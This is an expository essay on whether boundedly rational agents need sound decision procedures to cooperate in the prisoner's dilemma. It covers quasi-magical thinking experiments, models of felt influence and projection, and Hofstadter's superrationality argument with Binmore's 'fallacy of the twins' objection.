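# Does cooperation among boundedly rational agents require sound decision procedures?

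## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents with limited memory, time, computing power or reasoning skill. All real agents have such limits, and they often deal with others whose interests partly conflict with their own. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the textbook analysis, rational players defect. Agents with limited or faulty reasoning sometimes cooperate instead and end up better off, which raises the question of how far cooperation depends on reasoning well.

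Two players, Ann and Ben, play a game once, in separate rooms, and will never meet again. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each cares only about their own points. Ann reasons that she should cooperate because mutual cooperation would give her 2 points and mutual defection would give her only 1. Her argument is bad because it leaves out the other two possible outcomes, which she has no grounds for ruling out. Ben makes the same mistake, so both cooperate and get 2 points each. On the usual analysis, two players who had checked all four outcomes would both defect and get 1 point each.

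This shows, at least, that two agents can cooperate without reasoning well. It leaves open whether they could do so reliably, whether either would be safe with a different partner, and whether good reasoners could have reached the same result another way.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The table gives the payoffs, with Ann's points first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
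| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name and the story of two prisoners who can confess or stay silent come from the mathematician Albert Tucker. In a single game, only the order of the four payoffs matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 0 are suitable numbers. In repeated play, their sizes matter too. With these numbers, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 1.5 points a round, less than the 2 they would each get from steady cooperation.

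Ann does better by defecting whatever Ben does. If Ben cooperates, she gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and if he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists therefore say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Ben. To follow this argument, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and doesn't have to form a view about whether the other is rational. But the argument holds Ben's choice fixed while comparing Ann's two acts, a step that some decision theorists reject in special cases.

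Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A player who switches from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player gains a point by defecting, and if only one player defects, the other gains a point by defecting too. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and here both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium. Flood and Dresher seem to have seen the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

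### Games of known length

Repeating the game lets players answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, which can give them a reason to cooperate. But if both know the number of rounds, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. This method works out the last move first and then reasons back to the start. In a ten-round game, round ten is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because nothing comes after it, so both players defect. In round nine, both know they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The players end with 10 points each, when steady cooperation would have given them 20 each.

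The formal version uses a stricter notion than Nash equilibrium. The strategies must be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach. Only constant defection by both players meets this requirement.

Backward induction rests on much stronger assumptions than the dominance argument. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. This certainty must also survive contrary evidence, so that even after seven rounds of mutual cooperation, each player still expects the other to defect from round eight on. Real people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that some of the assumptions are unrealistic. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, the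 economist Rubinstein (1998) questions the method itself, because induction is a standard tool of mathematics but "not part of routine human reasoning". A player who does not act on the argument has therefore not necessarily made a mistake, and may have good reason to doubt a premise.

### What makes a decision procedure sound

A decision procedure is the steps an agent takes to get from what it knows to what it does. Rubinstein describes the "rational man" of economics as someone who asks what is feasible, what is desirable, and which feasible option is best. The rational man knows all his options, has a complete ranking of them, can do any calculation however long, and never makes a mistake. An alternative is satisficing, in which the agent goes through the options in some order and takes the first that is good enough. For example, an employer might read applications alphabetically and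 hire the first person whose test score passes a set mark.

Very different procedures can produce the same behaviour. Rubinstein shows that a satisficer who always considers options in the same order and applies the same standard makes choices indistinguishable from those of someone maximising a preference. So an observer who sees an agent cooperate learns little about the agent's procedure. Rubinstein compares three reasons a player might give for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" doesn't determine what the players do when both use it. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires the player to know the opponent's intentions, which depend on the player's own act. Rubinstein finds nothing illogical in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me", provided that the player can inspect the opponent's procedure.

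Success here can mean at least three things that are easy to confuse: valid reasoning from beliefs that the evidence supports, a choice that a stated decision theory recommends, and a good outcome. Suppose a bag holds 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, and there is a prize for guessing the colour of the next ball drawn. One player counts the balls, guesses red, and loses when a blue ball comes out. The reasoning was valid and the choice was the recommended one, but the outcome was bad. A second player guesses red because red is a lucky colour, which is the recommended choice made for a bad reason. A third decides that blue is "due" after a run of reds, guesses blue and wins, although both the reasoning and the choice were bad. A fourth works out the odds correctly but says "blue" by a slip of the tongue, so the reasoning is valid but the choice is not the recommended one.

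A sound decision procedure reasons by valid steps from beliefs the evidence supports, and picks the act those beliefs favour under a stated decision theory. A good outcome is no part of the definition. (Logicians also speak of a sound proof system, one that proves only true statements, which is a narrower idea.)

Luck evens out over many draws from the bag, and the careful player wins nine times in ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap between sound reasoning and good results comes from the payoffs, so it doesn't even out. However many new pairs play a single game, two players who follow the dominance argument get 1 point each, and two who make Ann's mistake get 2 each.

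Good results are weak evidence of a good method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a program that labels every credit-card payment legitimate. Because fewer than 3 per cent of payments are fraudulent, the program is right more than 97 per cent of the time, but it never catches a fraud. The same entry distinguishes standards of coherence, which concern whether an agent's commitments fit together, from standards of accuracy, which concern whether the agent gets the right answer. An agent can meet either without the other, and meeting one may make it harder to meet the other.

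### Two decision theories

The definition of soundness mentions "a stated decision theory" because there is more than one. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the results. Unlike causal decision theory, it gives weight to what an act indicates about matters the act cannot affect.

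Ann should defect under both causal and evidential decision theory, because she has no evidence that Ben's choice is correlated with hers. If she knew that Ben was a near-copy of her, cooperating could be rational under evidential decision theory, but she should still defect under causal decision theory. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, so whether someone judges a cooperator's reasoning to be flawed can depend on which theory they accept.

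### Errors and limits

An error is an invalid step or an unsupported belief. A limit is a bound on memory, computation, depth of reasoning or precision, and an agent can reach one without making an error. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under the standard theory of probability, people should know everything that follows logically from what they already know, so the bettor should compute the digit. But that would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize was worth. A bettor who guessed in that case would fall short of the theory's ideal without being foolish.

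Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the term bounded rationality, built his programme on cases like this. In 1955 he set out to replace the perfectly rational man of economics with behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have. He pointed out that a player who fully applied one standard game-theoretic method to chess would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon later distinguished substantive rationality, behaviour that suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, from procedural rationality, behaviour that results from appropriate deliberation. Rubinstein drops the substantive requirement and keeps a broad version of the procedural one, which behaviour meets if it comes from some strategy of reasoning and not from mere impulse. Ann's bad argument would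 probably pass that test. Procedural rationality in this broad sense therefore covers both limited agents and mistaken ones, who still need to be distinguished.

Errors and limits need to be separated partly because they have different remedies. Someone can remove an error by pointing it out, at least in principle, whereas a limit stays until the agent gets more time, memory or computing power. Rubinstein disagrees with some economists who conclude that errors are of little interest because they would vanish once people learned of them. He argues that in real life there is rarely anyone to correct people, and that if many traders in a market believe that 1 + 1 = 3, their belief may affect the market.

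It is sometimes hard to tell whether a bias is an error. Many people think that three heads followed by a tail is more likely than four heads in a row. For exactly four tosses of a fair coin they are wrong, because each sequence has a 1 in 16 chance. Over five tosses, though, 4 of the 32 possible sequences contain three heads and then a tail, and only 3 contain four heads in a row. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argue that people only ever experience limited runs like these, so the popular answer may be correct for the question people have in mind. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long accused Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of treating every bias as an error, when some biases help people in the environments they live in. There is a similar disagreement about consistency. Nobody can check all of their beliefs against one another, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's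 *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists therefore doubt whether complete consistency is the right standard for human beings.

Agents' limits can also make possible a result that unlimited agents would prevent. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes the director of a business school who wants to admit only candidates with transitive preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Candidates fill in a questionnaire about their preferences and know the rules their answers must satisfy to pass. They are willing to cheat, but only by starting from their true answers and changing a single one to repair a rule they have broken. The director can choose rules such that every transitive candidate passes, some of them by lying, while every candidate with circular preferences fails. Perfectly rational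 candidates would all find a passing set of answers, so the test would be useless.

### What "requires" could mean

Cooperation can occur without sound decision procedures, so it does not require them in the strictest sense. Ann and Ben cooperate without them, and biologists have observed cooperation even in microorganisms, which do not deliberate. The remaining question is whether unsound or limited agents cooperate for some systematic reason or only because their mistakes happen to match, as Ann's and Ben's do.

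Soundness does not guarantee cooperation, which is a separate question from whether cooperation requires it. In a single prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theorists with sound procedures both defect. If the game repeats with no known end, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium when the players care enough about the future, but constant defection is also an equilibrium, and sound players could settle on either.

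The most plausible claim is that cooperation cannot last, or cannot be safe, without soundness. An agent is exploitable if an opponent can lead it to cooperate while the opponent defects. Safety alone is easy to achieve without soundness, since a player who always defects out of superstition is not exploitable. It is harder to be safe and still cooperate with those who would cooperate in return.

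Four questions help to test these claims against any particular case:

1. What is wrong with the agents' reasoning, or what limits it?
2. How does cooperation follow from that error or limit?
3. Would correcting the reasoning end the cooperation?
4. Could an opponent who understands the reasoning exploit it?

Calling the agents "irrational" does not answer the opening question. Rubinstein holds that a model is bad if its agents violate a requirement of rationality and it gives no reasoning procedure to explain the violation. For Ann and Ben the procedure is clear. They compare two outcomes and ignore the other two, and they cooperate because both ignore the same two. Correcting only Ann leads her to defect, which gives her 3 points and Ben none, while correcting both gives them 1 point each. An opponent who knows how Ben reasons can defect against him, as the corrected Ann does, in every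 game they play until he reasons differently.

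## Players who act as if their choice moved the other player's

Some people cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma as though their choice would lead the other player to make the same one. They know the choices are separate, and many of them defect once they learn what the other player has done. Ann and Ben cooperated because they happened to make the same slip, but a habit of thought that many people share could produce cooperation more regularly.

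### Cooperation that disappears with knowledge

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, compared how people play when they know the other player's move with how they play when they don't. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky 1993) gives the main results. Eighty people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer for real payoffs. They faced a different unknown player each time and got no feedback, so they couldn't build a reputation or learn from experience. In one of the games, a player got 85 for defecting on a cooperator, 75 for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 25 for cooperating with a defector. Players cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know the other's move.

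This pattern violates the sure-thing principle from Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Under the principle, someone who would prefer one act to another if a condition held, and also if it did not, should prefer that act without knowing whether the condition holds. The principle applies only if the choice has no effect on the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who would defect after learning that the other player had defected, and also after learning that the other had cooperated, should defect without knowing the other's choice.

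Some players might cooperate under uncertainty without being inconsistent, because they would return a known cooperator's favour and expect the other player to cooperate. But there are too few such players to explain the result. Even if the 3 per cent and the 16 per cent were different players, they would account for only 19 of every 100 choices. Unless people were choosing partly at random, at least 18 of every 100 choices under uncertainty were choices to cooperate by players who would have defected on hearing either answer.

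These players may be engaging in what Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking. Magical thinking is the mistaken belief that an act can influence an outcome it has no causal link to, for example that picturing a number before rolling a die can affect the roll. Quasi-magical thinkers act as if they held such a belief without really holding it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may feel that someone in the same position will make the same choice. The player then compares only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Once the player knows the other's move, one of those two outcomes is impossible, so there is no longer a reason to compare them.

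Later experiments found the same pattern, though not always as strongly. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked players what they believed the other would do instead of telling them. Li and Taplin ran another version in 2002. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, tested 88 students, who each played 40 games. Eighteen of these were prisoner's dilemmas, with six payoff tables in three versions each, which gave 528 sets of three choices to compare. Busemeyer and colleagues told their players they were playing against a computer, whereas players in the original experiment and in Li and Taplin's were also playing a computer but believed they were playing other people.

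The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices. *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009) collects the figures. For Croson's experiment, the first two columns refer to the players' beliefs about the other player's move.

| Experiment | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
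| Croson | 33 | 68 | 70 |
| Li and Taplin | 17 | 34 | 40 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9 | 16 | 34 |

In Croson's experiment, cooperation under uncertainty was only 2 points above the higher of the other two rates, and in Li and Taplin's it was 6 points above. Busemeyer and colleagues consider both results less convincing than the original. They found a gap of 18 points, close to the original 21, so the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from two of the four experiments.

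### Putting a number on the supposed influence

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, model this idea with one new quantity, α. A player acts as if the opponent had a probability α of matching the player's choice and a probability 1 − α of choosing independently. A player with an α of 0 is the standard player of game theory, who always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma.

Let P be the probability that an opponent who chooses independently will defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Ann would calculate her expected points as follows:

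- Cooperating: α × 2 + (1 − α) × [P × 0 + (1 − P) × 2]
- Defecting: α × 1 + (1 − α) × [P × 1 + (1 − P) × 3]

If the opponent matches her, cooperating gains her one point, because she gets 2 instead of 1. If the opponent chooses independently, cooperating loses her one point whatever the opponent does. P therefore drops out when she subtracts the second line from the first:

α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1

Ann prefers to cooperate when α is above 1/2 and is indifferent when α is 1/2. Her view of independent opponents does not affect this preference.

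Suppose that α is 0.6 and that Ann expects 80 per cent of independent opponents to defect. She values cooperating at 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.36 points and defecting at 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.16 points, so she cooperates. If she expected only 10 per cent of them to defect, the values would be 1.92 and 1.72, and the difference would still be 0.2. But her choice does not influence her opponent's. If 80 per cent of her opponents defect, she will average 0.4 points by cooperating, compared with 1.4 by defecting. If her opponent reasons as she does, both cooperate and get 2 points each.

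P drops out only because the gain from defecting is the same against a cooperator as against a defector. In the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, defecting gains 10 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while mutual cooperation is worth 45 more than mutual defection. To cooperate, a player needs an α of at least 10/55, or about 0.18, if they expect independent opponents to cooperate, and at least 5/50, or 0.10, if they expect them to defect. Even a weak sense of influence would therefore be enough to make someone cooperate in that game.

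Apart from α, Daley and Sadowski's players make no mistakes. They maximise expected points, and in equilibrium their estimate of P matches how often people defect. Daley and Sadowski treat α as a cognitive error, but evidential decision theorists would dispute this when the players are similar enough.

The model also implies that people will cooperate less as the rewards of defecting grow, which is consistent with experiments. Daley and Sadowski cite work by Charness and colleagues in which cooperation fell from 60 to 23 per cent as those rewards increased. In the mildest of those games, defecting gained a quarter of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection whatever the other player did, so under the model the 60 per cent who cooperated must have had an α of at least 0.2. In the harshest game, defecting gained four times that difference against a cooperator and exactly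 that difference against a defector. The 23 per cent who cooperated there would have needed an α of about 0.63. That is a very strong sense of influence over a stranger, and some of those players may have had other reasons to cooperate.

### When only some people think this way

People in a large group may act as if others' behaviour went along with their own, even though nobody could suppose that a single choice decides everything. They might vote, for example, because they feel that if they stayed at home, people like them would too. In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Hammond (2008) studies a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains when more people cooperate but each person does better by defecting. He calls quasi-magical thinking in this setting "rational folly" and contrasts it with the "foolish rationality" of players who all defect.

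His result is easiest to see if pairs of people meet at random and play for 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If a share s of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2s points and defectors average 1 + 2s. A standard player takes s as fixed and defects. A quasi-magical thinker expects s to be higher after cooperating than after defecting, and cooperates only if the difference is more than 0.5. Someone who expected 60 per cent of the population to cooperate after cooperating themselves, and 40 per cent after defecting, would expect 1.2 points from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, and would defect.

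Now suppose that only some people think quasi-magically and that everyone knows how many do. The rest always defect, so thinkers can't expect a rate of cooperation higher than the share of thinkers. If 80 per cent are thinkers, each can hope for up to 1.6 points by cooperating, which is more than the 1 point each would get if everyone defected, so they can sustain cooperation. If only 40 per cent are thinkers, each can hope for at most 0.8 points by cooperating, so they defect too.

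With these payoffs, cooperation therefore requires more than half the population to be thinkers. Hammond shows that, in general, the payoff from cooperating when every thinker cooperates must be higher than the payoff from defecting when everyone defects. This condition is not sufficient, because the thinkers must also feel that enough depends on their own choice.

A player in Daley and Sadowski's model can cooperate even when everyone else is a standard player, but Hammond's thinkers can't, because they accept that they have no influence over standard players. The two models agree if α is no higher than a player's chance of meeting another thinker. The threshold of 1/2 for α then becomes a threshold of 1/2 for the share of thinkers.

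It isn't always best for everyone to cooperate. Having every citizen vote, for example, is rarely worth the combined effort. Hammond imagines that each person gets a random signal suggesting whether to cooperate, and that thinkers follow it. If 80 per cent of people are thinkers and the best rate of cooperation is 60 per cent, three-quarters of the population should get the signal to cooperate. The signal can't produce the best rate if the share of thinkers is lower than that rate. Hammond also concedes that quasi-magical beliefs involve self-deception, which should make economists uncomfortable with this way of achieving cooperation.

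### Other explanations

Three experiments count against the explanation that people cooperate because they care about others or want to treat them fairly. A player who wants to return kindness should cooperate most with someone who has already cooperated, but Shafir and Tversky's players did so less than half as often as when they did not know the other player's choice. Players in Busemeyer and colleagues' experiment cooperated 34 per cent of the time with an opponent they knew was a computer program. Daley and Sadowski cite an experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues in which one player chose the payoffs for both while the other was passive. The players who set the payoffs chose selfishly more often than in the ordinary game, although they had a greater chance to be generous.

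Kindness may still explain some of the results. Players cooperated more with known cooperators than with known defectors in all four experiments in the table. Daley and Sadowski report that Clark and Sefton found evidence against Shafir and Tversky's pattern when people repeatedly played games in which one player moved first. Repetition may have made players think more about returning favours.

A more serious difficulty for quasi-magical thinking is that similar effects occur when there is no other player. Shafir and colleagues describe a study in which 98 students imagined having just played a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. 69 per cent said they would play again if they had won and 59 per cent if they had lost, but only 36 per cent if they didn't yet know the result. They seem to have wanted a definite reason to play again, either that they could afford a loss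 after winning or that they could hope to recover one after losing. Some of the cooperation under uncertainty may likewise come from a general difficulty in thinking through each possibility, but this doesn't by itself explain why uncertainty pushes people towards cooperation in particular.

Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tried to separate the effect of the task's difficulty from that of players' sense of influence over the other player's move. Thirty-three people played against a computer, sometimes for awkward payoffs such as 106, 94, 41 and 32, and sometimes for round ones such as 100, 90, 40 and 30. With awkward payoffs, they cooperated 27 per cent of the time when they didn't know the computer's move, and 11 or 12 per cent when they did. With round payoffs, they cooperated 20 per cent of the time when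 they didn't know the move and 16 per cent when they knew the computer had cooperated, which was not a statistically significant difference. Easier arithmetic should not weaken a belief in one's influence, so this result suggests that mental effort matters.

Hristova and Grinberg then told another 27 people that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session began. Cooperation under uncertainty was 21 per cent with awkward payoffs and 14 per cent with round ones, both 6 percentage points lower than in the first group. We would expect such a drop if people feel that they can influence only choices that are still open, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

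The psychologist Joachim Krueger and colleagues explain cooperation by social projection, the tendency to expect others to do as one does oneself. A player who projects treats her own choice as evidence of what similar people choose, and she can do this without feeling any influence over her opponent. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that her opponent will make the same choice as her. This fits with the threshold of 1/2 for α, because an independent opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect will match her choice half the time anyway. In several studies that Daley and Sadowski cite, defectors were more likely than cooperators to predict that their opponents would defect, which is consistent with both projection and felt influence. Both also give people a reason to stop cooperating once they know the other's move, so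 Shafir and Tversky's experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Morris and colleagues had one player choose before the other without revealing the first choice. Daley and Sadowski report that people in this experiment cooperated more when they moved first. If a player's choice is only evidence about what similar people will do, it is equally good evidence whether or not the other player has already moved. The result is easier to explain if people feel that they can still influence a choice that hasn't been made yet.

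Hammond notes that the biologist Joanna Masel used a Bayesian model of quasi-magical thinking in 2007 to explain why people contribute to a common fund when keeping their money would pay better. A Bayesian reasoner starts with an estimate and revises it as evidence comes in. In a simple version of this approach, a player starts by assuming that every possible share of cooperators is equally likely, then counts her own choice as one observation. She would estimate the share at 2/3 if she cooperated and at 1/3 if she defected. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she would still defect, because she would expect 1.33 points from cooperating and 1.67 from defecting, but with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25 she would cooperate, because she would expect 58.3 points from cooperating and 48.3 from defecting.

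Her own choice affects her prediction of the other player's choice less as she sees more of what other people do. After watching six others, three of whom cooperated, she would expect 52.8 from cooperating and 54.4 from defecting, so she would defect. This projection should therefore fade with experience, whereas a fixed α would not. Shafir and Tversky gave their players no feedback, so nothing in the experiment would have weakened the projection.

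*A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) explains the same results without assuming that players see a link between their choices. In its model, a player treats cooperating and defecting as two gambles, imagines one possible result of each, and picks the act with the better imagined result. The player draws the two results separately, so they can involve different moves by the same opponent. For example, cooperating might yield 75 if the opponent cooperates and 25 if the opponent defects, while defecting yields 85 or 30. Cooperation then wins only when the player compares 75 with 30, the same comparison of mutual cooperation with mutual defection that Ann made.

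In the model, pairs of payoffs that differ more are also more likely to come to mind. If the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and each pair comes to mind in proportion to its difference (10, 45, 60 or 5), the player will cooperate 45 times in 120, or 37.5 per cent. The full model uses a slightly more complicated weighting. If the player knows the opponent's move, 75 and 30 can't come up together, so the player always defects. Ordinary limits on how many possibilities people consider could therefore produce roughly the rate that Shafir and Tversky observed.

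Nobandegani and colleagues also show that players in the model cooperate less if they imagine more outcomes before choosing. They cite a consistent finding from another study, in which people with higher general intelligence cooperated less. They describe the model's cooperation as rational given limited mental resources. That is generous, since the player is comparing payoffs from two different moves by the same opponent, but more thought would correct the mistake. The model doesn't explain why people cooperate more when they move first, so that result still favours the view that players feel they can influence the other's choice.

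Pothos and Busemeyer propose another model, in which people's beliefs about what the opponent will do shift towards what they intend to do. The model combines beliefs and intentions using the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum system. The average cooperation rates in the four experiments were 16, 34 and 45 per cent, in the order of the table's columns, and the model gives 19, 35 and 43. They argue that models based on ordinary probability can't produce this pattern, but their proof covers only one class of such models, and the sampling model, which uses ordinary probability, does produce it. A close fit to these three averages is therefore weak evidence for any of the explanations.

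### Removing the cooperation and profiting from it

Telling players the other's move removes most of the cooperation, whether it came from a sense of influence, projection or hasty comparison. Players who know the other's move have only two outcomes to compare, and defecting gives the better one. Arguing with quasi-magical thinkers about cause and effect might do less, because they already accept that they can't influence the opponent. If two of them both came to reason in the standard way, each would lose a point, as Ann and Ben would.

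A standard player can exploit a quasi-magical thinker as the corrected Ann exploits Ben, and doesn't need to know who the quasi-magical thinkers are. If 37 per cent of opponents cooperated in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who always defected would average 1.74 points, against 0.74 for one who always cooperated. This doesn't settle whether natural selection would remove quasi-magical thinkers, since they do well when they meet one another.

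Exploiters would have to keep their moves secret. If opponents knew they were facing a defector and cooperated only 3 per cent of the time, as in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, the defector's average would fall to 1.06 points. But people who want to cooperate would also lose by revealing their moves. Only 16 per cent of players cooperated with a known cooperator, and at that rate someone who cooperated openly would average 0.32 points, less than half of what they would average in secret.

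## The argument that similar reasoners must choose alike

Quasi-magical thinkers act as if the other player's choice matched their own, although they know they can't influence it. Some writers argue that a careful reasoner should expect the two choices to match when the players are alike, and should cooperate for that reason. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport gave a version of this symmetry argument in 1966, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis defended another in 1977 and 1985. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) describes Davis's argument as aiming to show that reason prescribes cooperation under certain conditions. The best-known version is in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983) by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who also tried it out on his friends.

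### The argument step by step

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both players are rational, and both know this.
2. They have the same options, payoffs and information, so they face the same problem.
3. The problem has one rational answer, so they will choose alike.
4. The outcome will therefore be either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.
5. Each player gets 2 points from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection.
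6. So each player should cooperate.

Ann also compared only the two matching outcomes when she first played Ben, but she had no reason to ignore the others. The first four steps are meant to provide one.

Hofstadter compares step 3 to arithmetic. Two children at opposite ends of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 if they do it correctly, and neither influences the other. Suppose one of them is about to write 49, notices the mistake and writes 39. She should now expect the other child to have written 39 too, but nothing on the other child's paper has changed. In the same way, a player who decides that defection is rational should expect other rational players to have decided the same, so she can't expect to take advantage of them. The argument therefore applies even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes, whereas a feeling of influence should weaken once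 the other player has moved.

Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. Superrational players need only ask which choice would be best for each of them if everyone made it.

Sometimes the best common choice is a random one. If both players cooperate with probability c, each expects 1 + c points in the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so they should always cooperate. If a lone defector got 5 points instead of 3, each player would expect 1 + 3c − 2c² points. This is highest when c is 3/4, so superrational players would defect a quarter of the time and expect 2.125 points each, compared with 2 if they always cooperated.

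Step 3 assumes that every such game has a single rational solution. Senci (2021), in *Revisitando críticamente nociones de similitud en la teoría de juegos comportamentales*, calls this the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi, and notes that the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden reject it. If they are right, two rational players could answer the same problem differently. But a defender of the textbook analysis can accept the doctrine and everything up to step 4, because in that analysis both rational players defect and so choose alike.

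### Hofstadter's trial

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and offered them a single game with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, paid by *Scientific American*. Each friend gave one answer, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He told them to get as much money for themselves as they could and not to consult anyone, and he described them all as about equally bright.

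Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision but defected because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much, so he defected. Buresh used his own thinking as evidence of what the others would do, but then treated their choices as fixed when he made his own.

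None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter quotes gave the superrational argument. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about money gained by cooperating, and Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Hofstadter's friends were clever people with the same information, but they did not choose alike. Even a married couple, Dorothy and Peter Denning, split, with Dorothy defecting and Peter cooperating. If one of the defectors had accepted the symmetry argument and switched, they would have received $18 instead of $43. The trial doesn't refute an argument about ideal reasoners, however. Hofstadter had not set out the argument in his letter, and he later wished he had stressed the players' rationality.

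Hofstadter then invited the public to enter a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. People could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. He estimated that 10,000 readers would think about it seriously. If each had rolled a 6,667-sided die and submitted one entry only if a particular face came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people replied. Although 1,133 asked for a single entry, others asked for numbers so large that the prize was effectively zero. A few people wrote to say they had rolled a die and stayed out.

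### The fallacy of the twins

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins. He objects to the step from "we will choose alike" to "I am choosing between the two matching outcomes". The first statement is a prediction, and it doesn't take away any of the player's options. Ann may be sure that she and Ben will both cooperate, but she could still defect while he cooperates and get 3 points. She has to compare cooperating with that possibility to find out whether it is her best choice.

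Binmore (2015) begins *Why all the fuss?* with a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" Hofstadter treats much the same question as the classic argument against defecting. The argument has force if one person's choice is a guide to everyone's, but not if the others will do the same thing whatever that person chooses.

All the usual arguments for defecting depend on the mismatched outcomes. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three: mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, defecting guarantees at least 1 point while cooperating might yield none, and defecting strictly dominates cooperating. If mismatches were impossible, cooperating would guarantee 2 points and defecting only 1. Neither player could change strategy alone, so neither could gain by doing so, and defecting would not do better against any fixed choice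 by the other player. The dispute is therefore about whether a player is entitled to ignore the mismatched outcomes.

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno studies this question using the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. He starts from a common definition of a rational choice as one that is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. By this definition, it is rational for Ann to cooperate if she believes that Ben will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. A critic who accepts the definition therefore has to find fault with Ann's belief.

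Critics usually say that the belief conflicts with the fact that the players choose separately. Bonanno turns this into the condition that the moves Ann thinks Ben might be making must stay the same when she imagines choosing differently. If Ann expects Ben to cooperate, she must still expect this when she imagines defecting, and she will then prefer to defect. But someone can break this condition and still have consistent beliefs, so the critic needs a further claim about what it is reasonable to believe about causes.

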